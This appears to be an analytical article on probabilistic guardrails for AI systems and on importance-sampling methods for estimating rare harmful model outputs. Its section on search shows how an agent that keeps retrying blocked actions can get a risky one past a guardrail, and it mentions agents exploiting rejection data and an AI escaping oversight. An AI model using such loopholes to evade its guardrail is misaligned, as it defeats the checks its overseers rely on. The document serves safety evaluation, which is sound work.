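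More training data may improve a model's reliability on rare events only slowly. Text contains a few very common words and a great many rare ones, following a power law. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses a simplified model to study the probability that a language model will produce something it saw only once in training. With m training items, this probability is proportional to m^(1/b − 1), where b describes the power law and is close to 1 for text. If b is 1.1, halving the probability takes about 2,000 times as much data.

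### Forecasting ordinary events

In 2026, AI systems roughly caught up with expert human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion from a separate benchmark.

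Some of these systems also forecast unlikely events fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found models decently calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about likely ones. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scored forecasts on 1,367 events, OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9.

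Neither study provides much evidence about the accuracy of one-in-a-million forecasts. If all 1,367 events had a true probability of one in 10,000 and a forecaster gave each of them a probability of one in a million, there would be an 87% chance that none of the events happened, in which case the forecaster would get a nearly perfect score.

Successful bots often avoid extreme forecasts. Most winners adjust their forecasts afterwards and cap them at a minimum and a maximum, according to *FutureEval*, a summary by Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the tournament. In spring 2026 Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Caps are sensible in a contest of that size, because a bot gains little by distinguishing one in 1,000 from one in a million and can lose a lot from a single confident mistake. But a guardrail with a minimum of 1% would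 give a pancake recipe the same estimate as the earlier toxin instruction, which has a one-in-1,000 risk.

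## What does estimation error do to a guardrail's guarantee?

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct conservatively for the dangerous errors a learned predictor will make. The correction has to cover those errors and still let useful actions through, which is hard when the rejection threshold C is one in a million.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives several partial answers but does not apply them to very small probabilities, so the tail calculations below are inferences from its definitions.

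### A margin as large as the threshold

The simplest correction is a safety margin. Suppose we know that the predictor's output Q differs from the posterior P_n by at most m. If Q is below C − m, P_n must be below C, and the guardrail can release the action. Bengio and colleagues make this argument for any range of probabilities, and add that more computing power shrinks the margin. With C at 0.1 and m at 0.01, the guardrail releases actions with Q below 0.09, so the margin makes it only slightly stricter.

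With C at one in a million, the same margin makes the guardrail block every action. Even if the model outputs zero, P_n could be 0.01, which is 10,000 times the threshold. A guardrail cannot certify any threshold at or below its own error margin. An error margin of 0.01 would be good by ordinary standards, since the best language model in the life-table study by Michael and colleagues was off by 0.025 on average.

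A margin can also be a ratio. If Q is always within a factor of 100 of P_n, the guardrail can release any action whose Q is below C ÷ 100, however small C is.

| What we know about the error | Release if C is 0.1 | Release if C is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Q is within 0.01 of P_n | Q below 0.09 | Never |
| Q is within 5 in 10 million of P_n | Q below 0.0999995 | Q below 5 in 10 million |
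| Q is within a factor of 100 of P_n | Q below 0.001 | Q below 1 in 100 million |

A guardrail against catastrophe needs either a very small absolute error or a known limit on the ratio between P_n and Q. The 2026 paper assumes that the absolute error shrinks with training, but this does not limit the ratio. If Q is one in a billion and P_n is one in 10,000, the absolute error is only about 0.0001, but P_n is 100,000 times Q. Training does little to correct this error because the error barely changes the loss.

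There is also a small probability β that the error exceeds the margin m. Then P_n could be anything up to one, so the average probability of harm per query could be as high as C + β. For C to be a useful bound, β must also be around one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 3 million test queries without a failure, and the tester would need to know P_n for each one, which nobody can compute.

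Bengio suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the system should also estimate how far to trust each of its answers. The guardrail could then reject any question for which the estimate is unreliable. This would catch many bad estimates at ordinary probabilities. But if C is one in a million, the guardrail can release something only when the top of the confidence interval is below one in a million. The part of the network that estimates the error would have to be accurate at that scale, despite the same shortage of data.

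### Confident mistakes that become rare

The 2026 paper also defines a weaker property called epistemic caution, which concerns only confident mistakes. For a given level ρ, the predictor fails on a query if Q is below ρ ÷ 2 while P_n is above ρ, or if it breaks a matching rule for probabilities close to one. The predictor is cautious at level ρ if the share of queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

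At a ρ of 0.01, a predictor that outputs one in a million when P_n is 0.009 does not count as having failed, although its estimate is 9,000 times too low. To support a C of one in a million, ρ must also be about one in a million. The proof then requires the absolute error to fall below 5 in 10 million on nearly all queries. Bengio and colleagues assume that training eventually reaches this accuracy, but they don't say how quickly, so a developer cannot work out how much computing power is needed.

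A guarantee that covers "nearly all" queries can also allow many failures. If a service sends a billion replies a day and the predictor fails on one query in a million, it fails 1,000 times a day. Bengio and colleagues accept that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. Queries about actions that could cause a catastrophe are likely to be among these rare queries.

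### What clipping does to the log-odds rule

The log-odds rule has an advantage over a fixed threshold because it compares two estimates, so an error that changes both by the same factor cancels out. In the earlier example, where answering raises the risk from one in a million to fifty in a million, the guardrail would still withhold the answer if the predictor underestimated both figures by a factor of 100.

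Errors that differ between the two estimates do not cancel. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, independently of the other, the estimated rise is typically off by about 1.6, more than twice a threshold λ of 0.69.

Clipping probabilities at the floor ε causes a different problem. The table shows the effect when ε is one in a million and λ is 0.69.

| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it answers | True rise in log-odds | Rise after clipping | Decision |
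|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 6.9 | 0 | Release |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 in a million | 7.3 | 0.4 | Release |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 9.2 | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 10 in a million | 30 in a million | 1.1 | 1.1 | Withhold |

In the first row, answering makes the harm a thousand times as likely, but the guardrail detects no change. Whenever the risk of abstaining is below ε, the rule in effect compares the answer's risk with ε. With λ at 0.69, it then withholds only answers with a risk of at least 2ε. This makes it an ordinary fixed threshold, no longer sensitive to ratios in the range where that sensitivity was most useful.

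A developer could choose a much lower ε, but the rule would then depend on the difference between estimates such as one in a trillion and one in 100 billion. If that difference is mostly noise, the guardrail will withhold harmless answers, such as pancake recipes. A sensible ε is therefore the smallest probability at which the estimates are still informative, and finding it requires testing the predictor's accuracy in the tail. The number format also limits how small a nonzero estimate can be. In the 2026 design, the predictor stores each probability as a binary fraction with a fixed number of digits, so the smallest value above zero is about one in a million with 20 digits and about one in a billion with 30.

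### From one answer to a whole deployment

The threshold λ applies to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues add a second limit, A_safe, for the whole deployment. It caps how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of harm, according to P_n, compared with a system that never answers.

Meeting the first limit does not guarantee meeting the second. Suppose the probability of harm starts at one in a billion, and each of 20 answers nearly doubles the odds. Every answer stays within a λ of 0.69. If the guardrail treats earlier answers as part of the context, it compares each new answer with the risk those answers already created. After 20 answers the odds have grown about a millionfold, and the probability of harm is about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable releases can add up in this way. They say developers must check, or assume, that even a guardrail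 with the exact posterior would stay within A_safe.

One suggested remedy is to divide the total among the releases. To keep the total rise at 0.69 over 20 answers, λ would have to be about 0.035, a 3.5% increase in the odds. For the chatbot with 365,000 risky replies a year, λ would have to be about two in a million. A predictor with ordinary errors could not detect a rise that small.

Bengio and colleagues also mention keeping a running total, but they leave the design of such schemes to future work. Random errors would accumulate in this total instead of cancelling, because the rule counts any fall in the log-odds as zero. This weakens the apparent advantage of a running total, which is that most replies should use up none of the allowance. If the estimated rises for harmless replies scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, each reply adds about 0.004 to the total on average,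 so about 170 of them would exhaust an allowance of 0.69.

### The theorem on dangerous predictors

The paper's central theorem is about which predictor the training process produces. It counts a predictor as dangerous if the system that it guards would exceed A_safe. The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands, so that those in one band have nearly the same training loss, and it uses two quantities:

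- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad, which has nothing to do with the threshold C, is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band.

The theorem is then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous predictor after training is at most one in a billion. This is because the dangerous share of each band after training is at most the product of these two limits, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot be higher.

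The guarantee depends on whether the two factors, R_shell and C_bad, are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together, and few of the ways a predictor can be wrong have that pattern. They expect C_bad to be small because training never scores a predictor on what happens after someone uses it, so nothing steers training towards dangerous predictors. They admit that nobody can compute either factor in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

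The argument is most convincing for harms that need sustained effort, such as an AI system slowly escaping human oversight. It is much weaker for harms that take a single mistake. Releasing one working instruction for a toxin requires only one underestimate, so there is no long pattern of errors to make dangerous predictors rare. The paper covers harms that need one very large error, but if the training objective behaves like log loss, an error can be large as a ratio and still barely increase the loss, so predictors with and without it could easily be in the same band.

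The safety case's stated scope excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, along with misuse and adversarial queries. Most of the tail errors in the previous section are honest mistakes of this kind. The theorem also measures danger by P_n, so a predictor that copies P_n perfectly counts as safe even if P_n greatly underestimates that danger.

A stricter A_safe reduces the risk that a predictor can carry without being called dangerous, but it also classifies more predictors as dangerous and may raise R_shell, so it would not solve the problem. For readers who doubt the two factors, the paper has a simpler result that does not need C_bad. As Q approaches P_n, the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses P_n itself. This result applies only in the limit, which no real predictor reaches.

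### Ten thousand mistakes or one

To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that would make all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

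Bengio and colleagues call this an "unstructured independence heuristic" and say that the theorem does not assume independence. But the exponent comes entirely from assuming independence, and one network with one set of weights makes all 10,000 judgements. Suppose one predictor in a million has never learned to recognise gradual manipulation. It misses every such reply, so at least one predictor in a million makes all 10,000 mistakes, however many users there are.

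Milder dependence also has an enormous effect. Suppose predictors' error rates still average 1% but follow a beta distribution, a standard way to model such variation, with a correlation of 0.09 between any two judgements. The probability of 10,000 mistakes is then about 10^−35, which is still negligible but larger than the original figure by a factor with almost 20,000 digits. The result depends on how common the worst predictors are, which cannot be determined from the 1% average.

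In the interview, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could not do except by incredible luck. This makes sense when the network guards its own answers, because random answers are of no use to anyone. It is harder to apply to a guardrail for a separate agent. An untrained network's outputs may all be close to 0.5. Its harm estimates for releasing and abstaining are then almost equal, so the rise in log-odds is near zero and the guardrail lets everything through. As noted in the paper, such a network would rarely give a harm estimate below a low fixed threshold, but the log-odds rule depends only on the difference in log-odds between the two estimates.

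If the agent is harmful, nearly all the predictors in such an untrained band are therefore dangerous. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, so it would be close to one and the theorem would guarantee nothing. A sharper version in the paper's appendix treats each band separately, which solves the problem once training has moved the predictor to a band with a lower loss. The guarantee then depends on how many of the predictors in that band have the same blind spot, which nobody has measured.

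### How a search finds the guardrail's mistakes

When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, the agent will usually try another. Suppose it has 1,000 possible ways to complete a task, each with a true harm probability of one in 1,000. The predictor's estimates of these probabilities are typically off by a factor of ten. The error in the base-10 logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent for each action.

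With C at one in a million, an action passes only if its estimate is at least 1,000 times too low. That is an error of three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.00135. The probability that at least one action passes is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1,000 ≈ 0.74

The guardrail then releases an action a thousand times as risky as its threshold allows. The result is very sensitive to the typical size of the errors:

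| Typical error | Standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm | Chance that a given action passes | Chance that at least one of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| Factor of 6 | 0.75 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.03 |
| Factor of 10 | 1 | 0.00135 | 0.74 |
| Factor of 32 | 1.5 | 0.023 | Almost 1 |

The same errors do little damage when nothing selects for them. Suppose the agent proposes one action per task and accepts the guardrail's decision. Suppose also that one proposal in 1,000 has a risk of one in 1,000, and the rest have a risk of one in a billion. If the guardrail's estimates are typically off by a factor of ten, the released actions have an average risk of about 2.4 in a billion, far below C. A test on ordinary proposals could therefore make a guardrail look excellent, even though an agent that keeps trying would probably get past it.

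Adding a margin by requiring Q to be below one in 100 million reduces the chance that any of the 1,000 risky actions passes to about 0.0003. But it also blocks 84% of actions with a true risk of one in 10 million, which is well within the original threshold. And an agent that can generate ten million risky variants still has a 94% chance of finding one that passes.

Real errors would not be independent. A thousand rewordings of one command probably share most of their error, so they may amount to only a few separate attempts. But a capable agent does not search at random. In the interview, Bengio said that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might find loopholes if it had data on which actions the guardrail had rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and there will always be some way around it.

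His remedy is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that training does not push the agent towards actions whose risk the guardrail cannot estimate well. This may work for an agent that LawZero builds. But its first planned product is a guardrail for existing commercial models, which other companies have trained separately. Operators can still limit retries and keep records of rejections out of the models' training data.

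Even with exact Bayesian calculations, a guardrail can underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions. In the gambling-machine experiment, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the guardrail based on the worst plausible theory overestimated the risk. With a large plausibility cut-off α, it did so more often than guaranteed. But it usually underestimated the risk for levers with a true explosion probability of 0.5, so the good overall record came from less dangerous levers.

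### The chance that the calculation is wrong

So far the predictor's errors have had a known size. There is also a chance that the whole method is flawed in a way nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this limits how small a credible risk estimate can be. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

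P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in 1,000. The chance of a flaw followed by catastrophe is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Lowering that estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total probability of catastrophe.

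A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

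Their main case is particle physics. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean the collider was dangerous.

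The CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano objected to this reasoning because one could apply a 1-in-1,000 chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10^−40, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes. Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The stakes affect whether the correction is worth making, but they don't change the probability.

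The paper's better reply is that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so a flaw in our reasoning gives us no more reason to fear dropping it than holding on to it. Ord and colleagues also accept that some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as the odds of winning a lottery. The floor therefore depends on how likely the harm would be if the argument failed. That probability is usually a guess and is the weakest part of the method, but we can use even rough guesses to tell when an estimate is too low to believe.

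Suppose a guardrail's predictor estimates an action's risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it fundamentally misjudges this kind of action, in which case the probability of harm is one in 100. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, ten times a threshold of one in a million. Averaging over theories does not remove the risk from misjudgment, because the posterior accounts for doubt about which theory is right but not for a software bug, a missing theory or a Q that is far from P_n. Ord and colleagues make the general point that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

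The same correction would be close to zero for a pancake recipe, because a recipe does no harm even if the predictor misjudges it. An operator can therefore lower the floor by limiting what an action could do if the predictor were wrong. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same reason. They praise a later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three reasons why black holes would be harmless, each of which would still apply if the previous ones failed.

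In the server example, an offline backup could serve this purpose. Suppose that, because the predictor may be flawed, there is a one-in-100,000 chance that deleting a folder destroys the only working copy of the customer records. If the backup fails in one of every 1,000 practice runs, the risk of permanent loss falls to one in 100 million, but only if the two failures are independent. The agent must therefore not be able to reach the backup.

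## How does importance sampling estimate a rare event?

A guardrail's mistakes matter less if the model it guards rarely produces anything dangerous. An operator who wants to rely on this needs to know how often the model does so, but counting dangerous outputs is too slow when the rate is near one in a million. With importance sampling, a tester draws samples from a different distribution in which dangerous outputs are common, then corrects for the change by weighting each sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one.

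### Weighting each draw

Let p(x) be the probability that a model writes the reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The behaviour rate μ is a sum over all possible replies:

μ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Now take another distribution q, the proposal, which must give some probability to every harmful reply the model could write. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

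μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × h(x)

Because the new sum is an average over draws from q, the tester can estimate it by drawing n replies from q, giving each harmful one a weight of p(x) ÷ q(x) and each harmless one a weight of zero, and averaging the weights. If q makes a harmful reply 1,000 times as likely as the model does, that reply gets a weight of 1/1,000 each time it is drawn. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly μ.

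The method suits language models because both probabilities are easy to compute for any reply by multiplying its token probabilities. This requires access to the token probabilities.

Suppose a chatbot can write a harmful reply in two versions, A and B, with a total probability of one in a million. The table compares two proposals.

| Reply | Probability under the model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
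|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 8 in 10 million | 0.4 | 2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Version B | 2 in 10 million | 0.1 | 2 in a million | 0.5 | 0.4 in a million |
| Harmless | The rest | 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | 0 |

With the good proposal, 100 draws contain about 50 harmful replies, each with a weight of two in a million, so the average is about one in a million. The relative error is 10%. Naive sampling would need 100 million draws to reach the same error.

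A perfect proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but the good proposal shares its most useful property by keeping version A four times as likely as version B.

### How a poor proposal fails

The poor proposal also produces a harmful reply half the time, but that reply is almost always version B. In 1,000 draws there is a 99% chance that version A never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.2 in a million, five times too low. The tester would see nothing wrong, because an error bar calculated from the weights in the sample would be only about 3%.

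In the other 1% of runs, version A usually turns up once, and its weight of 0.08 pushes the estimate to about 80 in a million. The average over all runs is still right, but that doesn't help a tester who has only one run. In general, the relative error of n draws is

√[(Σ p(x)² × h(x) ÷ q(x)) ÷ μ² − 1] ÷ √n

With 1,000 draws, this is about 3% for the good proposal and 800% for the poor one. The sum becomes huge when q gives a tiny probability to a harmful reply that accounts for much of μ.

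A proposal can also miss the event altogether. If it raises the rate of harmful replies only from one in a million to one in 100,000, then 1,000 draws have a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate is zero.

Weights are harder to keep stable for long replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so modest differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of a 400-token reply's weight has a standard deviation of 2. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about seven, even though the two models nearly agree on every token.

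An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 1/k chance of being at least k times the true probability μ, since otherwise its average would exceed μ. For example, if the true probability is one in a million, there is at most a 1% chance that the estimate will be one in 10,000 or higher. There is no similar limit on the chance of an estimate that is far too low.

### One target token in a small transformer

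To compare estimation methods, researchers need rare events whose probabilities are known. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) created a test with such events, using three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers.

For each input, the transformer gives every one of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a raw score. It always outputs the token with the highest score, so the only randomness is in the input. Wu and Hilton specified eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. In each distribution, every token is independent of the others. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input makes the transformer output a particular target token.

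For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities, then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. These reference values are noisy at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model per target. With that many random inputs, naive sampling has only a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million event even once.

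### ITGIS: adjusting each token separately

Wu and Hilton call their first method Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. It uses gradients, which estimate how much the target's score would change if a different token stood at a given position. If s is the average expected gain from putting token x at position i, the proposal is

q(x at position i) ∝ p(x at position i) × e^(s ÷ T)

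The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. With T at 1, the proposal multiplies the probability of a token expected to raise the target's score by 2 by about 7.4, relative to a token expected to have no effect.

The gains depend on which inputs the method has drawn, and the inputs depend on the gains, so ITGIS improves both in rounds:

1. Set all the gains to zero, so that the first proposal is the original distribution.
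2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and run the model on them. Record the weight p(x) ÷ q(x) of each input that makes the target the top output, and zero for the others.
3. Compute the gradients for these inputs, average them, and blend the result with the gains from earlier rounds.
4. Build a new proposal from the updated gains and return to step 2.

After 256 rounds, the average of all the recorded values is the estimate.

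ITGIS adjusts each position separately, so it cannot represent dependencies between positions. Suppose the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The proposal can make one particular token more common in both positions, but it cannot favour matching pairs in general, so it will miss most of the high-scoring inputs.

### MHIS: a random walk through inputs

The second method, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling or MHIS, scores the input as a whole. If M(x) is the target's score for input x, the proposal is

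q(x) = p(x) × e^(M(x) ÷ T) ÷ Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z exactly would require running the model on every possible input, so MHIS cannot draw from q directly. It takes a random walk instead:

1. Start from a random input.
2. Choose a position at random and use the gradient to pick a replacement token, favouring common tokens that should raise the target's score.
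3. Compute an acceptance ratio. This compares the new input's probability under q with the old one's, and corrects for how easily step 2 moves in each direction. Z cancels out.
4. Accept the new input with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio is above one. Otherwise keep the old input.
5. Return to step 2.

A long enough walk visits inputs in proportion to q. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each so that the starting point would not matter, and used the next 2,048. The weight of an input x is Z ÷ e^(M(x) ÷ T). Z is estimated from the same walks, so the probability estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, although they found most of the error came from other parts of the method.

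Wu and Hilton published squared errors on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the eight distributions. Taking square roots turns these into typical factors by which the estimates were wrong:

| Model | Best constant guess | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which nearly always returns zero here. Both methods clearly beat the constant guess. ITGIS does worse on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

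These factors overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. They did so partly because the methods often returned zero, which has no logarithm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody would have those true probabilities in real use.

The events are also artificial. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a simple filter could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of text or actions in the world.

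### Whole replies from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a chatbot's full replies to a fixed question, so the randomness comes from its choice of tokens. Their proposal is a less safe version of the same chatbot, made by altering its activations. To keep the weights stable, they blend the altered version's token probabilities with the original's. They can also let the original finish a reply that the altered version started, because every later token then has a ratio of exactly one.

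Ordinary tests made five open models, with between one billion and about 14 billion parameters, look much safer than they were. Another model judged their replies to 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

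Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 draws per question mostly matched the rates from these 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling, and that 500 draws are enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary replies contain one harmful reply on average, so the measured rate is unreliable. Even with ten harmful replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues also left out every question with no harmful reply among the 10,000. A question with a true rate of one in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its measured rate is at least ten times too high. The agreement therefore supports the method down to about one in 1,000, but is little evidence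 for estimates such as five in a trillion for one question to Phi-4.

Such an estimate applies only to the exact wording of a question. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the chatbot. For the question above, the worst rewording had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times the original estimate. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, but ordinary sampling confirmed that wording matters. Across 100 questions, with 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

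### What happened when others ran the method

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran the method of Angell and colleagues on a small story-writing model. The event was a toxic story, which had an estimated probability of 12.4 in a million based on about a million ordinary samples. Over repeated runs of 14,336 draws each, the method's estimates averaged 16.7 in a million with a standard deviation of 37.2 in a million, and about 11% of the runs returned zero.

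With the same number of draws, naive sampling would have had a standard deviation of about 29 in a million, slightly lower than that of importance sampling, but it would have returned zero in 84% of runs. A few large weights probably caused most of the spread in the importance sampling estimates, as in the example with versions A and B.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 draws per run, the method's average estimates were 31% and 44% below the reference values for two kinds of harmful request and more than twice the reference value for a third. Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and made only five runs here, so these numbers are rough.

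Their alternative draws all its text from the original model. It writes many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies replies in the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. A bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In the toxic-story test, the best version was only about twice as efficient as naive sampling.

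The alternative gives a more accurate estimate when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues reused samples collected for one toxicity threshold to estimate the event's rate at a lower one. Lowering the threshold raised the rate from 44 to 289 in a million. Samples from the less safe proposal gave an estimate of 121 in a million, because that proposal rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as harmful. Samples from Liu and colleagues' alternative gave 285 in a million.

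Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling at much lower probabilities. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalise it for drifting so far from the original that the importance weights become unstable. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they can start without examples of the event, but they need a smooth signal to guide the training.

Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities down to one in a billion. When the event was the presence of certain tokens and had a probability below one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 draws from GPT-2, estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs. That is impressive for so few draws, but a factor of 16 is a wide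 margin for an operator with a fixed limit.

### Walking through whole completions

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from computational physics that needs no separate proposal model. The paper examines how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that a standard readability formula rates as hard to read. Every story was 100 tokens long and began with the same words.

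This method resembles MHIS, but the walk moves through stories instead of inputs. At each step, the program cuts the current story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The program is more likely to keep the new version if it is harder to read. This preference grows stronger over ten stages, so the walk covers both ordinary stories and extreme ones. A statistical method from chemistry then combines the stages and removes the effect of the preference.

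With about 400 million tokens, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could with the same number. Dorman and colleagues calculate that Google's Gemini processes that many tokens in about a second, so the cost would not deter a large developer. Outsiders could also apply the method through a commercial interface, because it requires only the model's text.

Dorman and colleagues consider the lowest estimates correct only to an order of magnitude, because some changed by nearly their full value when they doubled the number of steps. Yang and colleagues report that in their own tests, the sampler never found the event when its probability was below about one in 100,000. They suggest that small edits cannot reach kinds of text that are very different from the starting text.

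The hardest texts that Dorman and colleagues found were mostly nonsense, in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The formula counts long words as difficult, so the walk reached high scores with meaningless text. A search for harmful replies could likewise return many texts that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

### Adding up harmful replies

A tester can also obtain a lower bound on the rate of harmful replies with no sampling error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible replies as a tree whose branches are choices of the next token. The tester searches the tree for harmful replies and adds up their exact probabilities, counting each reply once. The search may miss some harmful replies, so the total is at most the true rate.

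The search can use any shortcut, because a poor one lowers the bound without making it invalid. Nazeri and colleagues follow branches whose activations resemble those of known harmful replies. They also assume that a reply with a harmful opening stays harmful, so they can add the opening's probability to the bound without exploring what follows.

Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for only about 10 to 100 ordinary replies. Naive sampling found no harmful reply in any of the published comparisons, and its 95% confidence intervals ran from zero to upper limits between 0.04 and 0.28. The tree search nearly always found a lower bound above zero on the probability of a harmful reply. These bounds ranged from below one in 10^33 to 1.3 in a million.

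If an operator accepts a behaviour rate of up to one in 10 million for a certain question, a lower bound of 1.3 in a million proves that the model exceeds that limit by at least a factor of 13. The proof depends on the definition of harm. In most of these experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained one of a few listed words, but a harmless reply might contain them too.

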